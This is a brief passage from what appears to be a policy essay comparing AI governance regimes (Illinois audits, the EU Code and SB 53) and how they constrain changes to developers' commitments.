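The Illinois audits and the EU Code's soft minimum standard will supply some of what SB 53 lacks. A developer covered by all three sets of rules would face requirements closer to the accounting rules than to the British code, but nobody would have to agree that its new commitment was preferable to the old one.
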